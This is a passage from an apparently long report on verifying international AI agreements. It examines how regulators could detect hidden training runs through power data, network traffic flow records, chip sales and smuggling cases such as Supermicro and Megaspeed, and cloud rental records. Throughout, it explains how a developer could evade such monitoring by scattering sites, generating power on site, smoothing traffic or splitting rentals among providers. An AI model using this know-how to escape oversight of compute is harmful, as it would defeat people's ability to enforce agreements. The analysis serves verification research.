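On paper, combining two methods helps a lot. If the regulator checked the flagged buildings with a second, unrelated test that had the same generous error rates, 81 hidden sites and 100 ordinary buildings would remain, and nearly half of the visits would find a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend pairing satellite images with electricity records for this reason, and they describe the two as independent. It is doubtful that their false alarms are independent, because a cold-storage warehouse has a flat electricity load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both tests would tend to flag it. The real gain from combining them would therefore be smaller, and nobody has measured it.

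### What the electricity company knows

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without another state's permission, by looking for consumption patterns that suggest a large cluster of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree, because the useful records belong to electricity companies, which would have to cooperate. A domestic regulator can order them to, but a foreign inspector can do so only if a treaty provides for it, and must otherwise rely on satellites.

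Grid operators learn about very large users long before those users switch anything on. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process in the United States. Smaller loads attract less scrutiny, and the legal thresholds for reporting them vary widely. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, set a default threshold of 75 megawatts for its new rules on large customers. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use. The Texas threshold would miss all four arrangements in the table, including the single site. The European threshold would cover the single site and every site in the ten-site arrangement, but none in the hundred-site arrangement. The directive also relies on owners to report their own sites, so it does little to detect a data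 centre whose owner never discloses it.

Smart meters cover much smaller customers. They typically record a building's electricity use every 15 to 60 minutes, which is enough to identify a load that stays flat day and night. Most shops and offices use far less at night, but refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and many factories do not, so they would make up much of what such a search flagged.

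Training has a more distinctive pattern on a shorter timescale. The chips compute and wait at the same time, so their power use can dip every few seconds. Epoch AI describes training loads as fairly predictable compared with those of running finished models, but a load can be predictable over hours and still have rapid dips. An ordinary smart meter would miss them. If a cycle lasts five seconds, as in Kryś and colleagues' example, a 15-minute reading averages 180 cycles into one number.

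The dips in power draw are also smaller at smaller sites. If each dip cut the load by a third, a 10-megawatt site would drop by more than 3 megawatts, while a 17-kilowatt site would drop by less than 6 kilowatts, about as much as a couple of electric ovens switching off. Low-communication training makes exchanges between sites rare, but chips within a site may still exchange results at every step, so the dips should still occur there. If inspectors already suspected a building, a fast meter on its power supply might detect them.

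An operator who generates electricity on site may leave no record with the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as a serious weakness of power monitoring, and they expect on-site generation to become less suspicious as governments encourage data centres to bring their own supply. Generators are visible from the air, though. In April 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, where the company was supposed to have 15. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could have shown the same thing. Such images help with a site of hundreds of megawatts, but probably very little with one of 100 kilowatts, because many ordinary businesses keep a generator.

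### Underground and underwater sites

Instead of dividing a large facility into small sites, an evader could hide it where satellites can't photograph it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. Once a site is running, seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. To find hidden rooms inside declared data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the buildings against their design information, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

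In September 2026, Teague and colleagues examined a hypothetical seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, housed in 75 to 100 sealed pods and drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. No underwater data centre close to this size exists. Microsoft's best-known trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kilowatts. China's Highlander is the only company that now operates underwater data centres commercially.

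An underwater operator could manage power and cooling at that scale, but not repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace parts by hand. The operator would need either many spare connections or a way to service the pods on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think only a well-funded state could do this, and only if it cared more about secrecy than about cost and time.

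If a state did succeed, the finished cluster would be hard to find. Natural variation in sea temperature would hide its heat except in shallow, calm water. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to hear them, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so inspectors would still need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

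Construction is much easier to spot. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster needs, and monitors can follow these ships by radar and tracking signals. They can also photograph the few shipyards able to build the pods. This would not help with a cluster finished before monitoring began, although Teague and colleagues expect the maintenance ships to draw attention later. They think a state that wants to cheat would find it easier to use underground facilities or data centres in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Those buildings might be easier to detect once running, but their construction would give monitors far less to notice.

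## Network traffic between sites

As a developer spreads a training run across more sites, each site uses less power and gives off less heat, but its network traffic doesn't shrink. Every site that trains its own copy of the model has to send an update covering the whole model, however few chips it holds. A regulator who could recognise those updates might therefore find sites far too small for a satellite to pick out.

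### How much a site sends

The average traffic from one site is roughly:

traffic per site = (P × b) ÷ (C × T)

P is the number of parameters in the model, and b is the number of bits the site sends per parameter. C is the factor by which any further compression shrinks the message, and T is the time from the start of one exchange to the start of the next.

INTELLECT-1, the open network's model from 2024, makes a good example because its developers published their timings. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe training 10 billion parameters on up to 14 machines at once, each with eight H100s. Every machine trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes. The machines then exchanged updates, which took about 7 minutes when they were spread over North America, Europe and Asia. The developers rounded each number to 8 bits and did not compress the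 updates further, so C is 1:

10¹⁰ × 8 = 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 10 gigabytes, for each exchange

8 × 10¹⁰ bits ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 30 million bits per second (30 Mbit/s)

The true figure was probably nearer 55 Mbit/s in each direction, because the machines averaged their updates by passing pieces around a ring. In a ring of n machines, each machine sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update, or almost 1.9 times its size for 14 machines.

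Ordinary data-parallel training would have needed to exchange 32 bits for each parameter after every step, or about every 23 seconds. The same formula puts that traffic at 14 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), over 400 times as much.

Rahman compares the traffic of a distributed run with home broadband. According to speed tests from April 2026, the average American connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s, while the average Chinese connection downloads at 207 Mbit/s and uploads at 47 Mbit/s. INTELLECT-1's average traffic would just fit within the American upload speed, but each exchange would have taken about 43 minutes, longer than the training between exchanges. Its machines actually had connections of 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s.

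However, most households use only a small part of their line's capacity. A steady 30 Mbit/s adds up to nearly 10 terabytes a month in each direction. A home that uploaded that much would look odd to its internet provider, so staying within home broadband speeds only partly helps someone hide a training run. The same traffic from an office or a small hosting company would be much less surprising.

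Total traffic also depends on the number of sites. If a developer divides the same chips among 100 sites instead of ten and leaves the interval between exchanges unchanged, each site draws a tenth of the power but sends about as much data as before, so total traffic grows tenfold.

### From bursts to a steady stream

The original DiLoCo method cut average traffic enormously by having sites exchange updates only every few hundred steps. Its successors have mostly changed when the data moves. Here is the formula applied to a model of INTELLECT-1's size and speed, using intervals from the published experiments and ignoring any pauses for communication:

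| Method | Bits per parameter | Steps between exchanges | Average traffic per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 32 | 1 | 14,000 Mbit/s |
| DiLoCo (2023) | 32 | 500 | 28 Mbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 | 100 | 18 Mbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 4 | 24 | 73 Mbit/s |

The newest method sends more data on average than the oldest, because its sites exchange each part of the model more often. But the original DiLoCo would leave the connection idle for about three hours and then send all 40 gigabytes at once.

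Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to avoid DiLoCo's bursts of traffic. Sites send the model in fragments, keep training while each fragment is in transit, and round each number they send to 4 bits. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes and the new method exchanged 1.1 terabytes, with similar scores on most tests. Peak traffic was an eighth of DiLoCo's because each fragment covered three of the model's 24 layers.

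In simulations, ordinary training needed a connection of 100 Gbit/s for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 300 Gbit/s for one with 100 billion, to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s at every size. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement barely rises because computation grows faster than communication as models get larger, which gives each message more time to arrive. A regulator therefore can't assume that much heavier traffic will reveal a bigger model.

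*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports similar simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres. With one training step per second, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s at 16 bits per parameter and 0.84 Gbit/s at 4 bits. These figures are higher than the averages in the table mainly because the simulated sites are much faster, so T is shorter. With five-second steps, the 4-bit figure falls to 0.17 Gbit/s.

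In Google's real-world test across four American regions, Decoupled DiLoCo ran at about the speed it reached inside one data centre. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, which made it practically unusable.

Sending fewer bits per number won't reduce traffic much further. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, going from 16 bits to 4 increased the model's error by 0.09 per cent, but going to 2 increased it by 32 per cent. Developers can still leave out most of the numbers. Covenant-72B, an open model, was trained this way, and its developers' updates shrank about 146-fold. Rahman calculates that with this kind of compression, a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP could need less than 40 Mbit/s at each site.

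A burst every 38 minutes is a fairly distinctive pattern to someone monitoring the network link. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a fragment at every step, so its traffic is close to constant. This makes it harder to tell apart from other steady uploads, although it never stops.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, computers that only generate attempts at tasks upload very little, but they have to download each new version of the model.

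In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with volunteers' machines. A central cluster updated the model and sent it out through relay servers. The volunteers' machines never had to upload an update to the model, yet they did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster, or roughly four-fifths of the total.

The machines uploaded little data. Each round used 4,096 attempts. If every attempt ran to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at 4 bytes each, the whole network would have uploaded about 160 megabytes per round, not counting the proofs attached to show that the work had not been faked.

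The downloads were much larger. Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the machines, at about 590 Mbit/s. A round of training took around 22 minutes, so if every round produced a new version, each machine downloaded about 375 Mbit/s on average, more than ten times the INTELLECT-1 figure. In 2025, reinforcement learning needed less coordination than pre-training but not necessarily less bandwidth. Delivery could be slow because the machines kept working with a slightly outdated model, which Epoch AI reports is often two to five versions behind.

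Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SparseRL-Sync* that more than 99 per cent of a model's parameters often stay exactly the same from one update to the next. Their system sends only the changed values and their positions, which cuts the data about a hundredfold, and the receiving computer reconstructs the new model exactly.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains why so little changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters by very small amounts, and computers usually run the model with each parameter rounded to 16 bits. Most adjustments are too small to change the rounded values. The method built on this finding also reduced model download traffic more than a hundredfold, and a version for exchanges between training sites used less than a seventeenth of DiLoCo's traffic in the largest test.

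A hundredfold cut would reduce INTELLECT-2's 375 Mbit/s to about 4 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of the average American upload speed. Even the monthly total, a little over a terabyte, would then be hard to call suspicious. Reinforcement learning starts with a pre-trained model, so a developer who also has to do the pre-training still produces that heavier traffic first, unlike one who starts from a published model, as the INTELLECT-2 team did.

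### Who could see the traffic

Internet providers have the widest view of small sites, because everything a customer sends passes through their equipment. They can record how much data a line carries, when, and which addresses it goes to. But a provider sees only its own customers' traffic, and a developer with sites in several countries would probably use several providers.

Cloud operators can see traffic entering and leaving the machines they rent out. Kryś and colleagues think the volume and destinations of this traffic might reveal a run split among several cloud companies, but they expect this to be difficult unless the companies share information. If a run were spread over ten companies, each would see one ordinary-sized customer exchanging data with a few outside addresses. Only someone with all ten sets of records could see that the customers were exchanging updates of the same size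 at the same times.

Internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other, bring many providers' data together in one building. They still miss a lot, because traffic on a company's private cables does not pass through them and traffic between two customers of the same provider may not either. Intelligence services may come closest to a full view, since they can tap cables and combine what they collect from several places. How well they could recognise a training run is not public, and an agency that found one might not want to reveal its methods to a treaty body.

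The network's layout affects what these observers would find. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, each machine sends its updates to a neighbour, so no single place receives all the traffic. Other methods have a hub. INTELLECT-2 sent every new model out from one cluster through its relays, and Decoupled DiLoCo's sites all send data to a synchroniser. If a hundred sites each sent 30 Mbit/s to a synchroniser in one location, 3 Gbit/s would arrive there. That is not much for a commercial data centre, but the hub's connection records would list every site in the run.

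### What encryption hides

Most internet traffic is now encrypted, including traffic from distributed training. INTELLECT-1's machines communicated over an encrypted private network, partly because the software that averaged their updates required a private network.

Encryption hides the content of network traffic, so an observer can't read the numbers in a training update or even confirm that they are parameters rather than, say, compressed video. The observer can still see the volume and timing of the traffic and the addresses at either end of each connection. Network engineers summarise these details in flow records, much as an itemised phone bill lists calls but not what was said. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) states that software can use such records to classify encrypted traffic.

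*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) attempts to identify the type of neural network being trained from the traffic between devices. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. DiLoCo grew out of the same family of methods, so its traffic should be broadly similar in form. *FLARE* (2025) pursues the same aim with wireless connections. It builds on earlier work that used the size and timing of encrypted packets to identify the websites people were visiting, even through the anonymity network Tor.

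These studies are less useful to a regulator than their titles suggest, because they address a much easier problem. Both start with traffic known to come from federated learning and try to identify the model. A regulator would have to search millions of lines carrying every kind of traffic for the few that carry training. There seems to be no published error rate for distinguishing a DiLoCo run from ordinary encrypted traffic. Ansari's figure of 95 per cent applies only to data centres whose operators cooperate.

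Cryptocurrency mining is a closer match, since network owners want to find hidden miners. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019) presents a system that looks for mining in the traffic passing through the switch between a company's network and the outside world. These conditions also favour detection, because the company owns the network, all the traffic passes through one point, and there are far fewer machines to check than in a country.

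Published accuracy figures for this kind of software also deserve some suspicion. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) reviewed classifiers for encrypted traffic and found that most had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because researchers relied on old datasets. In 348 experiments, they also hid parts of the input from leading classifiers and found that design mistakes had led to overfitting, meaning the software had learned quirks of its test data that would not help it elsewhere.

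False alarms are a problem here too. At a provider with ten million customers, a rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag 10,000 lines. Developers can also alter their traffic patterns, so Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very weak against both companies and states. However, Rahman adds that more research is needed to tell whether any such method could work.

The rating applies to searching for unknown sites. I expect traffic records to be more useful to an inspector who has already found a site.

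A building's connection records list the addresses it exchanged data with, so they may help inspectors find other sites, which the building's power readings can't do. If the addresses lead to other sites or to a hub, inspectors could ask internet providers for names and locations instead of screening millions of lines. They would need legal authority in each country involved and would have to act before the providers deleted their records.

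### Dedicated fibre

Large sites that train together by ordinary methods need far more bandwidth than a normal internet connection offers. A developer who needed hundreds of gigabits per second would want dedicated fibre, as in Epoch AI's 23-site sketch. Laying new cable requires permits, contractors and months of digging along public routes. Epoch AI therefore considers data centres joined by dedicated fibre easy to track.

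New construction isn't always necessary, though. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States has vast amounts of "dark" fibre, which is unused cable already in the ground. A company that leases some of it signs a contract with the cable's owner but digs no trench that could be photographed. A regulator with the power to demand such contracts could still learn which sites the cable connects, but a foreign observer probably could not.

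Low-communication training may remove the need for special cables, since ordinary links between data centres were roughly enough for the Google test that Douillard describes. If so, a developer with hundreds of small sites would have no reason to lay any cable, and Heim and Pilz's fibre argument would hold only for a company that trains in sync across several huge campuses. Satellite images and permit records would reveal those campuses anyway.

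## Chip sales and cloud rental records

A developer with hundreds of small sites may not need cooling towers or new cable, but it still needs at least as many chips as a developer with one large site. Heim, Pilz and Rahman all rely on this. Their argument also requires that sales records show who ends up with the chips, which is less certain.

### What the sellers' records show

The production of new AI chips depends on very few companies. ASML in the Netherlands makes the printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale for that step.

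Chip ownership is harder to track than production because no public register lists who holds each chip. Epoch AI estimates ownership mainly from financial reports. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, and compares the result with what some of them spent on buildings and equipment. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, discloses more than most, and reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024.

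Koopmanschap and Barten cited a count in July 2026 that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The count is apparently in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent of the world total, or roughly 20 million in all.

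Seven companies seem to own all the AI computing power that Epoch AI has traced. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's roughly 850,000 and xAI's 550,000 bring the sum to 15.7 million. This concentration supports Heim and Pilz's claim that only around a dozen companies could train at the frontier. It helps much less with detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 10,000 H100s could finish one in a month, and that is only 0.3 per cent of the 3.36 million in the mixed group.

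The estimates are too coarse to reveal such a small quantity. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the mixed group by about a million H100-equivalents, a hundred times the number in question. The ownership data also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace the total would have passed 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026.

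A government can get better records from the sellers. In May 2025, for example, the American Commerce Department asked Nvidia about direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its customer may not be the company that will run the chips. The server maker, in turn, depends on what the buyer tells it. The Singapore Police Force (2026) has charged a man with fraud for allegedly falsely telling Supermicro, an American server maker, that his company would keep the servers it bought and lease them out.

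Big orders attract more attention. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers diverted to China, so the inspection apparently didn't stop them. Orders for a scattered run could be much smaller, because a site with 16 H100s needs only two servers. Splitting the orders among separate companies wouldn't hide the total, but it may make the total harder to work out, because a seller could add up the orders only after learning that one developer was behind them all.

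### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Smuggling provides the best evidence that buyers can hide large purchases. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

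Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade.

To estimate chip smuggling to China, its researchers collected public allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains. Twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

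Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

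The two medians are fairly close, but ranges this wide were likely to overlap, and both estimates draw on some of the same cases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its study provides little independent support because Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on it.

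The export-side estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 per cent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. Epoch AI bases the median on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), not on data about chips. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

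If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China, the true total depends on the share of smuggling that investigators find. It would be about 190,000 if they find 80 per cent, 600,000 if they find 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they find 10 per cent. Epoch AI says the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between such rates.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and most of what is publicly known about them is still allegation.

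In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Willy Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. According to the indictment, the servers went to an intermediary company that lacked the capacity to use so many, and most then continued to China. The indictment gives an explicit value for only one set of shipments to China, $510 million in April and May 2025.

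Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish whether Liaw took part or prove the $2.5 billion figure. Epoch AI, writing before the plea, gave a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

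Prosecutors allege that in December 2025 Sun helped set up dummy servers and then lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on machines that were already in China. If that is right, inspectors need to confirm that the machines in a warehouse work and are the ones the manufacturer sold, not just count the boxes.

Suspicion about Megaspeed began with a discrepancy in its GPU count. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the discrepancy doesn't show where they are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

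American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that American and Singaporean officials inspected it in person. A criminal investigation followed. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that the police were tracing chips for the FBI and found no GPUs. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026), and the ministry has tightened checks on re-exports of AI chips.

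On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a weaker claim than saying diversion took place, in a filing quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and they are still investigating the company and six other people.

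Reuters has since reviewed internal records covering about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. One order was for 2,362 H100 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 18,900 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two weeks. Another order was for 2,248 servers with the newer H200. The records also contain an agreement to supply the same number of computing modules to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. These may be the same machines, bought to be rented out. Even with these records, Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who ultimately used all the equipment.

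### What smuggling implies for a hidden run

This evidence casts doubt on the claim that nobody can acquire large numbers of advanced chips without attracting attention. The low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 29 times what a month-long training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need. The median is more than four times the 146,000 H100s that could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days.

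A hidden training run would need one developer to collect enough of those chips, and the smuggling evidence doesn't show that anyone did. Much of the trade seems to be in fairly small sales. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The dealers could do business fairly openly because selling these chips inside China is legal. A developer evading a treaty that China had joined would probably find it harder to buy chips this way. Chinese officials may also know the location of chips that American officials have lost track of.

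Investigations are slow compared with training. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before they announced charges. Officials knew something earlier, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment. But 10,000 H100s can complete a training run in only 29 days. Sales records may be enough to identify a developer afterwards, but interrupting a run would require continually comparing sales with the chips actually on site, as a chip registry would allow.

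Smuggling keeps chips out of the sales records whether they end up in one building or 600. Ten thousand smuggled H100s on a single site would still draw 10 megawatts, which would make the building conspicuous. Scattering the chips would avoid this, so a developer who both smuggled and scattered them would be considerably harder to find than one who did only one or the other.

### Renting instead of buying

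A developer can also rent chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing to the cloud company that owns it, not to the customer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a list of chip owners would barely include two of the world's leading developers.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in Indonesia. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. This is true of today's frontier models, but the same chips could still reach a fixed training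 compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP. At Epoch AI's approximate rate of 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, INF Tech's rental could reach that threshold in about seven weeks and Tencent's in eight days.

Those deals each involved a single provider, whereas compute structuring would divide the work among several. The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that threshold, which is itself a crime.

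A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days would need about 2,930 H100s, ignoring the efficiency lost by scattering. If ten providers split the run equally, each would supply 293 chips and receive about $1.4 million, at the rate of $2 an hour per H100 that Epoch AI assumes in its check on CoreWeave's accounts. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion, so it would have little reason to notice such a customer. A small provider might notice, because 293 chips could be a large part of its business.

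Each provider would know the name on the contract, where the payments came from, how many chips the customer used and for how long, and how much data went in and out. It would not know about the other nine contracts, so its records would show the customer using only 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the real total.

A provider that looked inside the machines might learn more. With basic DiLoCo, it could find a full copy of the model and see that updates kept arriving from elsewhere, which would be good reason to suspect a larger run. Tan notes that cloud companies are technically able to monitor what customers run but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

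The company that owns the chips may not deal directly with the user. Microsoft rents some computing from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million in cloud agreements between its Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. In arrangements like these, the owner's customer file may contain only the name of the next company in the chain.

### What customer checks would add

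Banks have to establish who their customers are and who controls those customers, a duty known as "know your customer". Extending this duty to cloud companies would make their records much more useful, but it would not be enough to detect compute structuring. In the example, ten providers would each have an accurate file on a customer renting 293 chips. Somebody would have to combine the files to discover that one developer was renting all 2,930.

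The information-sharing scheme that Heim and Pilz have in mind would combine customer records from different cloud companies. These companies compete and would presumably rather not exchange customer lists, so a regulator seems the natural choice to combine them. The regulator would need only basic facts about each large rental, such as the verified owner, the type and number of chips, and the dates. Customers would not have to reveal their data or models.

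Matching cloud accounts by owner fails if each account appears to have a different one. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can conceal who is behind a rental, and that virtual private networks can disguise where the customer is. Connection records might still link the accounts, because the machines rented through them have to exchange training updates. Nobody seems to have tested how well this would work across real cloud providers.

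Tan suggests auditing customers who rent more than a set amount of computing. That limit would be hard to set if each provider counted only its own rentals. A limit of 1,000 chips would miss all ten accounts, while a limit of 200 would catch them all, along with many ordinary customers. Most of the checking would fall to the cloud companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, is already struggling to police hardware exports, according to government audits that Tan cites.

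Every provider outside the scheme weakens it. If four of the ten providers were in countries that did not take part, the regulator would see 1,758 chips instead of 2,930. That might still be enough to prompt questions, but the regulator would not see a developer who rented only from non-participating countries. Tan expects those countries to resist American checks on their data centres, and thinks the cost of compliance could push some of them towards Chinese chips.

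### Cloud rules in the United States

As of May 2026, when Tan's article appeared, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips, both abroad and in US data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security could attach conditions to the export of chips for foreign data centres, but had not historically used that power to restrict rentals. It had few tools for domestic data centres, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. Providers did have some reason to check names, because renting to Chinese customers was still subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on certain uses, as Epoch AI notes.

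The Biden administration took limited steps to restrict cloud access in its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration suspended before it took effect. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised version. The bill would treat remote access to chips as an export. If the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed, and could face civil and criminal penalties if they didn't.

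Tan also gives a reason for leaving rentals open. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer who rents from one may be easier to watch than one who uses its own chips. Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason.

The proposed checks are designed for export control, where the main question is who the customer is. A regulator looking for compute structuring also needs to know how much the same customer has rented elsewhere. An American developer that broke a domestic limit on training by renting from ten providers could give each one its real name and pass every check.

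## Consumer graphics cards and small company clusters

The records of chip makers and cloud companies mostly cover data-centre hardware. Gaming graphics cards can also train neural networks, and nobody keeps a list of who owns them. Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's gaming cards out of its count of the world's AI chips, although Long hopes to train on them. Kryś and colleagues asked in 2025 for a precise estimate of how much computing power developers could pool from consumer cards and small clusters.

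AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated that the world's GPUs and Google's AI chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to 4 million H100s, with a range of 1.4 million to 7.9 million. The estimate is based on market revenue, price trends and guesses about how long chips last. It combines gaming cards with data-centre chips and mostly measures them at 32-bit precision, at which they run slower than they do in AI training.

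### An estimate from shipments

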